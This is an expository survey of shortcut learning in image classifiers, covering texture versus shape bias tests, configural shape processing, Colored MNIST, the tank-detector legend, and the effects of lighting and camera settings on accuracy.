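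But the 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas six-by-six shuffling left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Shuffling also adds artificial seams, which considerably reduce accuracy on their own. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% when the researchers drew the seams of an eight-by-eight grid over unshuffled pictures, and 6.9% when they actually shuffled the pieces.

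The seams may also explain part of the modern network's advantage. Its training included pictures with rectangles blanked out or pasted in from other pictures, so it had practice with abrupt straight edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images could affect their results. The scoring rule also matters somewhat. They counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category instead, the basic network's score rose from 28% to 36%.

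Texture mattered more when the classes were finer. Across ImageNet's thousand categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after six-by-six shuffling. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebras, corn, guacamole and stone walls, which the model still recognised unusually well after shuffling, and Chesapeake Bay retrievers and bath towels, for which smoothing was especially harmful.

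Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on five medical and five aerial image datasets. Networks for medical images depended heavily on colour, except for one that classified grey chest X-rays. Networks for aerial images depended on texture more than networks in the other fields did. Farmland and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above, so texture is arguably a core feature in these images.

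### New stimuli and a ranking measure

Kim and colleagues agree that the cue-conflict test is unreliable, and they also object to the ratio used to measure shape bias. Suppose one network identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, and another identifies 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second identifies ten times as many shapes and textures. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at identifying textures but no better at identifying shapes.

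They also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet class, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. Most answers matched neither.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. Ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, appear as white contours on black. Ten that people recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. For each cue, Kim and colleagues calculate a sensitivity from the rank $r_i$ of the right class among all the network's answers to image $i$:

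$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

$N$ is the number of images. A correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second and 0.01 if ranked hundredth.

| Network | Shape bias, old test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
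| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary pictures, then ordinary only | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The BagNet behaves as its design predicts, which supports the new measure. The basic ResNet-50 is almost exactly balanced between shape and texture. Modern training made it much better at recognising shapes but left its shape bias unchanged. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to fool the network, more than tripled the shape bias but made the network worse at recognising both shape and texture.

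The network in the fourth row was the only one tested by Geirhos and colleagues that beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 76.7% accuracy against 76.1%. Its shape bias was practically the same as the ordinary network's, even though the paper's subtitle is *increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness*. It had become better at recognising shapes, but it still classified images by texture when shape and texture conflicted.

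Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression study, saying that it does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. They compared the suppression test with REFINED-BIAS on 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. For some versions trained on pictures designed to teach shape, the suppression test showed a move towards texture, whereas REFINED-BIAS showed the expected move towards shape.

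This comparison assumes that the training had its intended effect, which the tests are partly meant to establish. The complaint about ratios is also weaker here than against the cue-conflict test, because Burgert and colleagues report the normal accuracy they divide by and score each cue separately. REFINED-BIAS is limited by its choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or surface, the expected effects of shape-focused training disappeared, so the balance between 0.56 and 0.57 may not hold for other classes.

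### Preference, reliance and recognition

Much of the disagreement arises because these methods measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue decides the answer when two conflict. Suppression measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy a network loses without a cue. REFINED-BIAS mostly measures recognition, meaning whether a cue alone is enough to identify the object.

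A network can favour a cue when cues conflict without needing it for accuracy. For example, a network might identify 90% of objects from shape alone and 90% from texture alone, and always follow texture when the two conflict. Its shape bias would be 0%, but smoothing away the texture would barely reduce its accuracy. The findings that CNNs classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and that they recognise smoothed photographs are therefore compatible. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper claims more than suppression can establish.

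The evidence supports a narrower version of the 2018 claim than the one usually repeated. CNNs with standard ImageNet training favour texture over shape in style-transfer images, and several groups have reproduced this with similar numbers. But "texture" in those images includes colour and small parts, the preference depends heavily on augmentation, and the networks use local shape extensively in ordinary photographs. The preference can still cause errors when an object has a surface typical of something else, as a leopard-print sofa does.

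### Vision-language models

Vision-language models favour shape more than ImageNet CNNs do, though less than people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these models on the original cue-conflict images, asking them to choose from the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When the models wrote short captions instead, average shape bias hardly changed.

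Much of this preference probably comes from the image encoder, since a CLIP model of the kind many vision-language models use has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their own encoders. The models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower than the encoder's to 7.4 points higher, and only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model therefore changes the preference in some cases but does not consistently shift it towards shape.

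Language may also have an effect earlier, during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language-guided training made image encoders rely less on texture and more on shape. It used conflict images with textures taken from other images, so the doubts about separating texture from shape apply here too.

Instructions can also shift the preference, within limits. Gavrikov and colleagues used a language model to search for prompts that would push InternVL-Chat 1.1 towards shape or texture, and its shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%. Prompts for texture generally had more effect than prompts for shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. In the original experiment, participants told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

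Newer models have the same difficulty with some other cues. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven cue conflicts, none of them between texture and shape. The closest was between the coarse structure of one picture and the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse picture 79.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B, an open model, 44.1%. Asking Gemma for the coarse picture raised this only to 56.5%, whereas asking it to read text laid over an object worked 98.7% of the time. Several of the cues for which prompting worked poorly were hard to recover from the encoder's output, so the language model barely receives the information that the prompt asks it to use.

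## Shape

Most research on shortcuts treats shape as the feature a classifier should use, but MM-SpuBench counts an unusual shape that resembles something else as a kind of spurious correlation. Its example is a deformed fruit that a model mistakes for a different fruit. The paper also lists shape first among an object's intrinsic properties and describes texture bias as a focus on texture "instead of shapes". Shape can therefore be a core feature or a spurious cue, depending on whether the object has its usual outline or looks like something else.

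### Global and local shape

Global shape is an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the form of small pieces, such as a corner, a hook or the curve of a handle. A large square whose sides are made of small arcs has a square global shape but curved local shapes. Most people would call it a square. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with such figures. CNNs that had learned to tell squares from circles consistently classified these squares as circles, and they classified circles made of small corners as squares.

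Global shape is not always more useful than local shape. Kim and colleagues point out that an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, so their shapes differ only locally. The arrangement of an object's parts can also change without changing its outline, as when the eyes in a face are moved further apart. According to *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, this arrangement matters a great deal for faces, but the position of the windows hardly helps anyone recognise a house.

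### The argument for shape

The argument for shape as the right cue is that people name objects by shape, and that shape stays the same when the surface changes. A classifier that relies on shape should therefore keep working on pictures with unfamiliar surfaces.

The evidence for the first step is strong. In the cue-conflict experiment, people chose the shape category almost every time. Similarly, Landau, Smith and Jones found in 1988 that two- and three-year-olds extended a new noun more readily to objects of the same shape than to objects of the same size or texture. People also recognise a ten-centimetre glass elephant at once, despite its size and material. But this evidence is about how people name things, and some nouns don't follow shape at all, such as "wood", which can describe both a plank and a spoon.

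Shape is a more dependable cue than surface for some classes but not for others. A sofa can have any upholstery, so its shape is more dependable. A leopard's fur varies little, while its outline changes whenever it crouches, runs or turns its head. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a CNN with 19 layers, on 40 silhouettes filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The network gave the shape's class a higher probability than the texture's class for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. They suggest that one possible reason is this difference in how dependable shape and surface are. The network's first answer was the shape's class for only 5 of the 40 pictures, and the texture's class for only 4.

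The third step assumes that a network favouring shape has learned to use shape as people do. Much of the research since 2018 has tested this assumption.

### Parts in the wrong places

Baker and colleagues also gave VGG-19 pictures of objects with little or no normal surface. The right class was among its top five answers for 2 of 20 glass figurines and 2 of 40 outline drawings. Its first answer for a glass goose was "web site". By the same measure, it got 20 of 40 solid black silhouettes right, so it was evidently using the contours in some way. But the score fell to 9 when the silhouettes were red, and its answers for the red cannon included "fire engine".

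The errors suggested that the network was using short stretches of contour. For example, it ranked "warplane" above the correct label for a glass shark, whose fins resemble wings. To test this, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local edges. In another they kept the global shape but gave the outline sawtooth edges. Ten people viewed each version for one second per picture.

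| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right class in top five | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 of 6 | 97% (on 24 other silhouettes) |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edges | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks have no access to global shape. That conclusion is stronger than six pictures can support, although the contrast with people is striking. Rearranging the parts lowered the probability that the network gave the right class, which was on average 2.26 times as high before the change as after it. Some of that drop may come from the local edges that the rearrangement disturbed. The sawtooth edges also introduced misleading evidence, and the network often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles. The experiment shows that the network relies on local contours when they conflict with global shape. A network could still have some information about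 global shape that its answers rarely reflect.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had earlier reached a more favourable view in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to very small differences in shape and explain many human judgements of shape. Their networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly. Baker and colleagues replicated the silhouette result but attributed it to local features. The hook of a hammer, for instance, distinguishes it from other tools with shafts, whereas telling two animals apart often requires comparing proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body. This would also explain why VGG-19 recognised 13 of the 20 man-made silhouettes but only 7 of the 20 animals.

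In 2022, Baker and James Elder used a more uniform alteration. They cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half left to right and rejoined the pieces. The resulting pictures, which the researchers nicknamed "Frankensteins", confused people but not the networks. The method has no effect on symmetrical objects such as vases, because the bottom half looks the same when flipped.

### Visual anagrams

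In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) rearranged the pieces of a picture without producing a nonsensical object. They made each pair of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

To make a pair, the researchers used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At every step, the generator made one prediction for the first animal in the original order and another for the second animal in the rearranged order. The researchers combined the two predictions, so the picture gradually came to fit both. They produced 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal and tested 86 trained models. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals:

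$$\text{configural shape score}=\frac{\text{pairs with both pictures right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing among nine animals would score about 1.2%. A classifier that only added up evidence from inside the pieces would give both pictures the same answer and score zero.

| Model | Configural shape score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with ImageNet labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
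| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and captions | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The best models scored close to humans, so it is no longer generally true that networks ignore the arrangement of parts. The claim fits older networks better, such as ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, although even this is more than a purely local rule could achieve. Because both answers must be right, a network that recognised 41% of the single pictures would score about 17% if its successes were independent.

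The ViT and the SigLIP model have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet but very different scores on the anagrams. Part of that gap may come from the test, because Doshi and colleagues matched SigLIP's output directly to descriptions of the categories but converted the ViT's answers from ImageNet's thousand classes. DINOv2 also answered in ImageNet's classes and still scored far higher than the ViT, so the conversion cannot explain the whole gap.

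A model might also use the seams where two pieces meet as a shortcut, since these differ between the pictures. The BagNets' low scores show that details within 33 pixels are not enough. But the pieces are about twice that width, so a network could still use a longer stretch of contour that crosses one seam, without using the whole animal's shape.

A test on DINOv2 gives better evidence that distant parts matter. The score dropped sharply when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed only more distant exchanges. The ViT with the low score depended less on distant patches.

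All the anagrams are generated paintings of animals in black on grey, so the scores may not carry over to photographs or man-made objects. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found a similar result with a different test, which broke the outlines of objects into disconnected fragments. People recognised half the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained, while most models were barely above chance. Larger models with more training data did better, and GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people.

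### Shape bias and robustness

Raising a network's shape bias does not make it much more sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) scored networks by how similar their internal response stays when a picture is shifted, turned or resized, minus how similar it stays when the picture's pieces are shuffled. A perfect representation of shape would score 1. Training a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, which greatly increases its shape bias, raised its score only from 0.242 to 0.250. In another group of networks, a method that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer raised shape bias by 47 percentage points but slightly lowered the score.

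The anagram study found the same pattern for stylised training, adversarial training and sparse responses. It also found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the cue-conflict images, without changing the networks, raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores about as much as stylised training did.

Robustness has a similarly loose connection with shape bias. Across the 86 models, Doshi and colleagues compared both scores with performance on other tests, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none:

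| Test | Correlation with shape bias | Correlation with configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy pictures | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Reliance on the object over the background | 0.32 | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.32 means that shape bias accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models in how much they rely on the object. How well a model uses the arrangement of parts is a better predictor, but this does not prove that it causes robustness. The models with the highest configural scores were transformers trained without labels or with captions, and that training may improve both configural scores and robustness. The argument for shape can therefore conclude only that recognising the arrangement of parts is associated with robustness, and that a high shape-bias score guarantees neither.

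### When the outline misleads

Some objects have the outline of a class they do not belong to. In the SpuriVerse collection, Yang and colleagues use the term "visual resemblance" for errors in which a model mistakes one thing for another because they look alike, such as a mannequin for a real person. Mistaking a toy car for a real one is a similar error.

Objects that have the shape of something but not its substance complicate the argument that classifiers should name things as people do. Baker and colleagues counted "elephant" as the correct label for a glass elephant because that is what people call it, but SpuriVerse treats "person" as the wrong label for a mannequin. The correct label depends on the question being asked. Someone who asks what a figurine depicts wants to know what its shape represents, while someone counting the people in a shop window wants the mannequins left out.

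For other classes, the outline is a weak cue. Kim and colleagues chose honeycomb, dishrags and brain coral as examples of classes that people recognise mainly by surface. A dishrag's outline changes each time it is dropped. A classifier that labelled a crumpled dishrag by its silhouette would be using the less reliable cue, but a cue-conflict test would still count that answer towards shape bias.

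### Correlation or resemblance

These errors can reasonably be called spurious correlations. Nearly everything with a human outline in ordinary photographs is a person, so the outline predicts the label but does not guarantee it. The outline also meets Neuhaus and colleagues' criterion for a harmful feature when a mannequin in an empty shop leads a model to answer "person". Yang and colleagues kept a case in SpuriVerse only if adding the suspected cue to generated pictures lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This is evidence that the cue causes the error, but it does not show that the model learned the error from an imbalance in its training data, since a convincing look-alike could also mislead a model trained on balanced data.

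Researchers who sort ImageNet errors usually separate resemblance from spurious correlation. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) has one category for confusions between similar classes and another for unusual examples of a class, such as the puppies of a dog breed. A deformed pear would count as an unusual example. The paper reserves "spurious correlation" for errors in the use of context. Peychev and colleagues likewise exclude pairs of closely related classes from their count of spurious correlations. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) lists similar-looking classes, such as typewriter keyboards and the classes closest to them, among the difficulties in examining ImageNet classes for spurious correlations.

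The two explanations predict different errors. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 people and 10 mannequins. If the model has learned that human outlines mean "person", it will label many mannequins "person" but few people "mannequin", and adding 990 mannequins should remove most of the errors. If the pictures show too little detail to tell the two apart, the model will still mislabel both people and mannequins after the numbers are equal. Neither MM-SpuBench nor SpuriVerse makes this comparison.

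Until someone does, "visual resemblance" is a better name for most of the examples MM-SpuBench lists under shape. The deformed pear has no separate cue to remove or swap, because the misleading outline is the pear's own. "Shortcut" fits when the picture contains clear evidence against what the outline suggests and the model fails to use it, as when it labels a round clock "plate" despite the visible hands and numerals. It also fits VGG-19's classification of the rearranged camel. A camel's parts always appear in the same arrangement in ordinary photographs, so a network can learn to recognise the parts without learning how they fit together.

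## Colour and lighting

An object's apparent colour in a photograph depends on both its surface and the light falling on it. "Colour" usually refers to a property of the surface and "lighting" to a property of the source, but a photograph records only their combined effect. A change in lighting can therefore change an object's apparent colour and cause a network that relies on colour to misclassify it.

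### Surface times light

For a matt surface, a pixel's value is roughly the share of light the surface reflects, multiplied by the amount of light that falls on it. This holds separately for red, green and blue:

$$\text{pixel}=\text{reflectance}\times\text{illumination}$$

In this invented example, each set of three numbers gives red, green and blue:

| Object | Reflectance | Illumination | Pixel |
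|---|---|---|---|
| White mug in orange light | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Orange mug in white light | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 |

No classifier could distinguish the two mugs from these pixels alone. The rest of the picture may help, because a white saucer beside the mug would also look orange in the first case but white in the second. Cameras do something similar in white balance, where they estimate the colour of the light and divide it out. If the estimate is wrong, the stored picture has the wrong colours.

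Too much light can also change a colour. Doubling the light on the orange mug should give 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, but a sensor that cannot record more than 1 stores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, which is closer to yellow.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of a colour shortcut is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They gave each picture a label and a colour in three steps:

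1. Digits from 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the pictures have their label flipped. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Pictures with the final label 1 become red and those with 0 become green, except that some get the opposite colour. These exceptions make up 20% of one training set, 10% of another and 90% of the test set.

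A rule that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in both training sets and the test set. A rule that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but 10% in the test set.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two facts about each picture: which half of the digits it shows and which colour it has. If the two training sets are the same size, the possible cases have these probabilities:

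| Which fact indicates the right label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both digit and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When the digit and colour indicate different labels in training, colour is correct about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to always follow colour, which gives 85% accuracy. At test time, when the two disagree, the digit is correct 96% of the time.

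Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A rule based on digit and colour can be expected to score at most 85% in training, so the network had probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test score was far below the 50% expected from guessing because it had relied mostly on colour, and the colours were reversed in the test set.

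This result shows what happens when a cue that predicts the label in training later reverses. It does not show that networks prefer colour to shape, although other experiments suggest that they often do. The flipped labels made colour the more reliable cue, so a person guessing the labels from the training pictures would also have done best by following colour.

The paper's own training method, invariant risk minimisation, compares the two training sets and penalises rules that depend on a feature whose reliability differs between them. Here that feature is colour, because the digit is equally reliable in both. The method scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. On a similar dataset in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), where each label had two colours, it did no better than ordinary training, whichever of two ways the training data was divided.

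Removing colour worked in both papers. In the original experiment, a network given no colour information scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, close to the 75% limit. But this approach requires someone to know in advance that colour is irrelevant. An ordinary greyscale conversion might also preserve some colour information. The usual formula gives green about twice the weight of red, so a pure green digit comes out about twice as bright as a pure red one, and a network could use brightness instead of colour.

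### When colour is part of the answer

Handwritten digits have no characteristic colour, but many objects do. For those objects, whether colour is a core feature depends on the task. A classifier that sorts ripe bananas from unripe ones should use colour, and converting the images to greyscale would remove most of the information it needs. For a classifier that names fruit, yellow is useful evidence for "banana" but not a requirement, because unripe bananas are green.

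A failure on green bananas could be either a shortcut or an invariance failure. Testing the classifier on ripe bananas recoloured green would help to tell which. A shortcut would be more likely if most of the wrong answers were "cucumber", and an invariance failure would be more likely if they were spread over many unrelated classes.

Lighting can make colour misleading even where colour is a core feature. Suppose a ripe banana reflects 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 of red, green and blue light, and the lamp above it gives 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The pixel values are then 0.48, 0.7 and 0.06. Because green now exceeds red, a machine that sorts bananas by colour might reject this one as unripe.

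Like other tests that remove a cue, greyscale tests can show that a classifier depends on colour, but not that the dependence is spurious. For example, the medical networks that Burgert and colleagues found to depend on colour may have been using real signs of disease.

The best-known task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, uses hair colour as the label. Hair colour is therefore the core feature and gender is the spurious cue, so the task is not an example of a colour shortcut, though it is easy to mistake for one. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-18, a small CNN, to separate grey hair from other hair colours. In their training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men, and the same share of those with other hair colours were women.

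When shown pictures of bald men, which have a gender cue but little or no hair, the network classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired. This suggests that the network used gender, but age could also explain part of the result, since bald men are often older and older people more often have grey hair. The network also had no way to answer "no hair". Hair colour would be the spurious cue only if the network had to predict gender instead.

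### The tank detector

In the most famous story about a lighting shortcut, the US Army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified the held-out test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on a new batch. Someone then noticed that in the original set, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

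*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, concludes that it probably never happened. The versions are set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and in some the tanks appear on sunny days instead. Depending on the version, the misleading cue is the brightness of the picture, the colour of the sky, the shadows or the time of day. In a version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the cue was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed.

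None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment. Many people know the story from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published it with Stuart Dreyfus in 1992. Their paper calls it a "legend" and gives no source, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks*.

The tank story may have started with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk he had attended about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He had also suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin did not say that anyone had tested this.

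The essay suggests that the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, explains that their system first reduced each photograph to a 32 by 32 grid of black or white points, using a Laplace filter, which compares each point with its neighbours. A simple version multiplies a point's value by four and subtracts the values of the four points around it. In an evenly lit patch where every value is 100, the result is 0, and it is still 0 if every value rises to 150.

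This makes it unlikely that the system measured total light. It could still have relied on shadows, as in some versions of the story, because the filter preserves their edges. However, according to the essay, the photographs seem to have been taken in similar light, and Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Most likely, people retold Fredkin's suggestion as if it were a finding.

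The essay quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, on a similar mistake that did happen. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles instead of the insects. Day-to-day changes in the room's lighting could have caused the same problem.

According to the essay, a modern CNN is unlikely to classify pictures by overall brightness, partly because developers often standardise pixel values and randomly brighten or darken training pictures. But Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) report in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that some modern networks do keep information about a photograph's exposure. They ran Flickr photographs through 47 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, and trained simple classifiers to predict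 the camera settings from the encoders' output. To stop the classifiers from relying on the picture's subject, they hid the central 95% of each photograph. The classifiers still predicted exposure, aperture and sensor sensitivity much better than chance, although the visible margin may sometimes have shown whether it was day or night.

Ramos and colleagues also found that such traces can cause errors, though they tested image processing and camera type rather than exposure. In one test, an encoder had to find a second photograph of the same object, taken with a different type of camera. One encoder's near-perfect score fell below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original photograph. Encoders therefore retain information that could support a tank-style shortcut, but these results do not show that they classify objects by exposure.

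### Brightness, shadow and time of day

The versions of the tank story blame different things that all go by the name of lighting, and they affect a picture differently.

Brightness is the overall amount of light. Halving it halves every pixel value, so the orange mug goes from 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios between the three values stay the same until the picture is so dark that noise hides them, or so bright that the sensor reaches its limit.

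The direction of the light determines where shadows fall. If a lamp on the left lights the white mug with an illumination of 1.0 on the left side and 0.25 on the shadowed right side, the pixel values are 0.8 and 0.2. A mug painted white on one side and dark grey on the other would give the same values in even light. A shadow can therefore create an edge where the object has none, and brightening the whole image does not remove it.

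Time of day can become a shortcut when it is associated with a place or a class. Suppose that 95% of a wildlife camera's raccoon pictures are taken at night and 95% of its deer pictures by day. A network could learn to answer "raccoon" whenever the picture is dark. Brightening the night pictures might not help, because many wildlife cameras use infrared light at night and produce grey pictures, so the lack of colour would still reveal the time of day.

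### The same pictures in different light

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen to measure the effect of real light. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

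When the camera chose its own settings, turning the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the network. With manual settings, the difference was as large as 18.2 points. The camera settings mattered much more than the lamps. With the lamps on, a ResNet-50 scored 79.0% across its five best manual settings and 4.5% across its five worst, compared with 86.3% on the original pictures.

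A screen produces its own light and room lamps only add reflections to it, so photographs of a screen are a poor test of room lighting. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore built ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, taken under six combinations of a left and a right lamp. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects were printed pictures, so the lamps supplied all of their illumination.

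The table compares the two datasets. "Automatic" means that the camera chose the settings, and "manual" is the average over 27 fixed combinations.

| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| SwinV2-B, a transformer | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
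| OpenCLIP-h, a large CLIP model | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g, trained without labels | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

The manual averages include some extreme settings. The longest exposure lasts 250 times as long as the shortest, the highest sensitivity is 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture admits about ten times as much light as the narrowest. Together, these make the brightest setting roughly 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some photographs must be almost entirely black or white. Errors on those photographs don't necessarily reveal a flaw in the network, since the details of the object may be gone.

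The automatic settings are a fairer test, and the losses are still large. Part of the problem is that cameras choose their settings to suit people. The 2025 paper instead took all 27 manual photographs and used the one that the network classified most confidently, even though some of the chosen photographs looked too dark or too bright to people. Over 12 networks, this raised average accuracy on prints from 34.2% to 59.8%. The object and the lamps were the same, so much of the lost information could be recovered with a better exposure.

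These experiments measure an invariance failure rather than a shortcut, because each picture appears under every combination of lamps and settings, so the light does not indicate the class. The training results in the 2024 paper also fit this explanation. Replacing half of a ResNet-50's fine-tuning pictures with photographs from the same studio raised its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some of that gain may come from adapting to one camera and screen. Two stronger methods of altering the training pictures by software greatly improved accuracy on digitally damaged pictures but slightly lowered it on ImageNet-ES, so software changes may be a poor substitute for real variations in light.

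A network could still have learned a lighting shortcut from ImageNet, for example by associating dark pictures with theatre curtains. This would also lower its accuracy on ImageNet-ES. Detecting the shortcut would require checking whether dark photographs of unrelated objects tend to get the same few wrong labels, which overall accuracy does not show.

### Recolouring and brightening photographs of people

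Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, compared colour and lighting with objects and backgrounds in tests of gender bias. In these tests, a vision-language model is given photographs of women and men, with questions that a photograph cannot answer, such as whether the person is selfish. One measure of bias is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. But if the women and men appear in different surroundings, the difference may come from the surroundings instead of the people.

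The researchers first tested how well each feature alone could predict gender in four benchmarks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For colour, they reduced each photograph to a grid of 8 by 8 coloured squares, and for lighting they also averaged the colour values within each square. They then altered each feature in the photographs and measured how much the bias score changed, as a percentage of its original value:

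| Feature | Gender predicted correctly | Alteration | Largest change in measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 56–68% | Shifted hues | 26% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | Changed brightness | 10% |
| Objects | 71–81% | Blacked out 10–30% of objects | 74% |
| Background | 58–66% | Blurred | 203% |

The last column covers the vision-language models tested. Lighting was only weakly tied to gender, and changing it had the smallest effect, as one would expect if a feature distorts the bias score only when it differs between women and men. Results from the PHASE benchmark partly support this idea. Lighting predicted gender 60% of the time in PHASE, compared with 50–52% in the other three benchmarks, and changing the brightness altered the bias scores of some CLIP models by up to 13%, far more than on the other benchmarks. The vision-language models showed no such increase.

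The percentages exaggerate some effects because the original differences can be small. If a model answers "yes" one percentage point more often for men, and blurring the background widens the gap to three points, the change is 200%. It is also hard to compare how strong the alterations are, since no amount of blur corresponds to a particular change in brightness.

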